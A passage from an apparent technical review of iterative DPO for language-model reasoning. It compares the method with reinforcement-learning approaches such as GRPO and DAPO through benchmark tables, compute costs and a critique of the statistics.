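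$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The new term counteracts DPO's tendency to make winners less likely. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a 200-token solution, its gradient with respect to the winner's log-probability is initially a tenth the size of DPO's. DPO's gradient shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair, while the new term's stays constant, so the two are equal once DPO's weight on the pair has dropped to 0.05.

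| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| One round of DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the dataset's solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the model's correct solutions | 65.2% |
| One round of DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| The same, with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| Two rounds | 78.0% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% |

The likelihood term added 11.3 points in the first round. It added 5.3 points on MATH and 2.0 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On GSM8K, the log-probability of correct solutions rose during training with the term and fell without it.

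Pang and colleagues ran plain DPO for only one round, so the fair comparison is between their method's 73.1% after one round and plain DPO's 61.8%. They have no iterative DPO baseline for the 81.6% their method reached after four rounds.

They did compare two rounds with a single round that used the same total number of pairs, a control that most work on iterative DPO lacks. The single round reached 74.8% and the two rounds reached 78.0%, so fresh responses added about three points. That difference is roughly two standard errors on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

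Gains then shrank quickly, to 3.1 points in the third round and 0.5 in the fourth. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs also fell, from about 20,000 to 11,000 to 5,000, because pairing answers by correctness requires a wrong answer as well as a right one, and the model gave too few wrong answers to some questions.

The likelihood term isn't always necessary. Lanchantin and colleagues added one to their online and semi-online runs and saw no benefit, which they attribute to the winners' probabilities not falling much anyway. A simple explanation is that the term corrects such a drop, so developers can check for one before adding the term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests instead that the term helps because the winner may be very different from what the model would write, but that explanation doesn't fit these experiments well, since the model wrote almost all the winners itself.

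### Matching reinforcement learning with less computation

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, tested whether iterative DPO could match reinforcement learning on mathematics. They first ran three rounds on Qwen2.5-7B, with labels from a reward model that scored each step of a solution. They retrained this reward model every round on new labels from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.

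| Round | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 64.2% | 86.4% | 55.6% | 20.6% | 56.7% |
| 1 | 71.8% | 90.8% | 61.6% | 26.5% | 62.7% |
| 2 | 73.0% | 90.9% | 63.4% | 28.7% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 91.5% | 62.6% | 34.2% | 65.8% |

Three-quarters of the third round's gain came from Minerva Math. One round with plain correctness labels had already reached an average of 63.0%, so the extra rounds and the retrained reward model together added less than three points.

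Tu and colleagues dropped the reward model when they compared iterative DPO with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 problems, using random pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Performance nearly levelled off after three rounds, so they raised the sampling temperature in later rounds to get more varied responses. They compared the result with SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, two reinforcement-learning models trained from the same starting model on the same number of problems.

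| | Start | Iterative DPO | SimpleRL-Zero | PURE-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.8% | 74.8% | 77.2% | 79.8% |
| Minerva Math | 15.4% | 35.3% | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 25.6% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 41.9% |
| AMC23 | 37.5% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| AIME24 | 16.7% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Average | 32.0% | 48.2% | 48.8% | 47.7% |
| Hardware | – | 4 A800s, under 1 day | 32 H100s, 1.5 days | 8 A100s, 1 day |

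The averages are practically equal, but they give too much weight to small tests. AIME24 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so one extra correct answer on AIME24 raises the overall average by 0.7 points. On the three larger tests, iterative DPO averaged 49.0%, SimpleRL-Zero 49.4% and PURE-VR 52.8%. The SimpleRL-Zero scores come from its developers' report, so the evaluation may have differed.

Iterative DPO took about 80 GPU-hours, less than the 192 for PURE-VR and the 1,152 for SimpleRL-Zero on faster chips. Sampling took at least two-thirds of the 80 hours. The whole loop can run on a single GPU in about three days.

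Tu and colleagues found that one round of DPO barely helped Llama 3.1 8B, whose average rose from 25.4% to 26.5% at best. They think this is because the model, unlike Qwen2.5, doesn't already tend to check its own work. That can't be a general barrier for Llama models, because Lanchantin and colleagues raised the Instruct version's Math500 accuracy by more than 11 points with semi-online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues started with a stronger model and used many more problems, either of which could explain the difference.

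### Comparisons from 2026

Zhang and Stratos (2026) compared semi-online DPO in *ReNCE* with GRPO and with DAPO, an extension of GRPO that, among other changes, discards prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with eight responses per prompt. For DPO, they made 16 updates between rounds of sampling and used every pair of better and worse responses.

| Method | MATH-500 | Olympiad | Minerva | AMC | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
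|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.5% | 44.7% | 41.7% | 55.7% | 32.5% | 19.2% | 46.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 93.5% | 59.6% | 46.6% | 78.0% | 37.5% | 31.7% | 57.8% |
| GRPO | 92.5% | 58.5% | 44.6% | 73.8% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 60.3% |
| DAPO | 93.5% | 63.2% | 46.3% | 82.5% | 49.2% | 35.8% | 61.8% |
| ReNCE | 93.2% | 62.6% | 46.6% | 78.9% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 63.0% |

GRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO comes from the two AIME tests, and DPO was ahead on the other four. GRPO also trained for 200 sampling iterations, while DPO trained for 80. DAPO's results are better evidence against DPO, because DAPO trained for the same number of iterations as DPO and beat it on four of the six tests. ReNCE, the new method, contrasts each correct response with all the incorrect ones. Part of its five-point lead over DPO comes from a difference in data, because ReNCE trains only on prompts where at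 least half the responses are wrong.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared a GRPO variant with offline DPO on Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant scored 58.0% on GSM8K, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. On the harder MATH problems, all five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of each other. The GRPO variant's advantage on GSM8K may therefore partly reflect learning the expected answer format. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under marking that accepted other answer formats.

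Li also trained DPO and 19 other preference losses, including IPO, SimPO and SPPO, with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO. This supports scepticism about small gains from new losses, but the test could miss fairly large ones. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so after correction for 19 comparisons, an equally variable method would have needed a lead of about six points to be significantly better. SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO in this test but two points better at 7 billion parameters.

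*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) includes a third comparison, which is less informative because the starting model already scored 94.0% on GSM8K. Accuracy was 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after online GRPO. On AIME26, the DPO model solved four of the 30 problems and the GRPO model solved six.

### Where iterative DPO is still competitive

Semi-online DPO is a serious alternative to GRPO for instruction following with a reward model. Qi and colleagues found that GRPO can also raise AlpacaEval scores considerably, but nothing here suggests that it reliably beats DPO with frequent sampling. DPO needs to hold only two responses per prompt in memory during an update. Sampling in rounds also suits labels that arrive in batches, such as human judgements, and tasks where an AI agent takes a long time per attempt.

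Iterative DPO is also a sensible choice for mathematics on a small budget. Tu and colleagues report that some companies and research groups already use it this way when they don't need the best performance. For large-scale training, they concede that DPO explores too little and may not keep improving. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a shift in reasoning models towards reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, search and tool use. In that setting, iterative DPO is now mainly a baseline that takes little compute.

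Iterative DPO can still be a strong baseline if researchers sample often, give it the same number of responses and problems as the new method, and try the likelihood term. SFT on the model's correct responses takes even less compute. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that it was competitive with GRPO, and that GRPO's main advantage came from discarding prompts with no correct response. Iterative DPO discards those prompts automatically, because it needs a correct response to form a pair.
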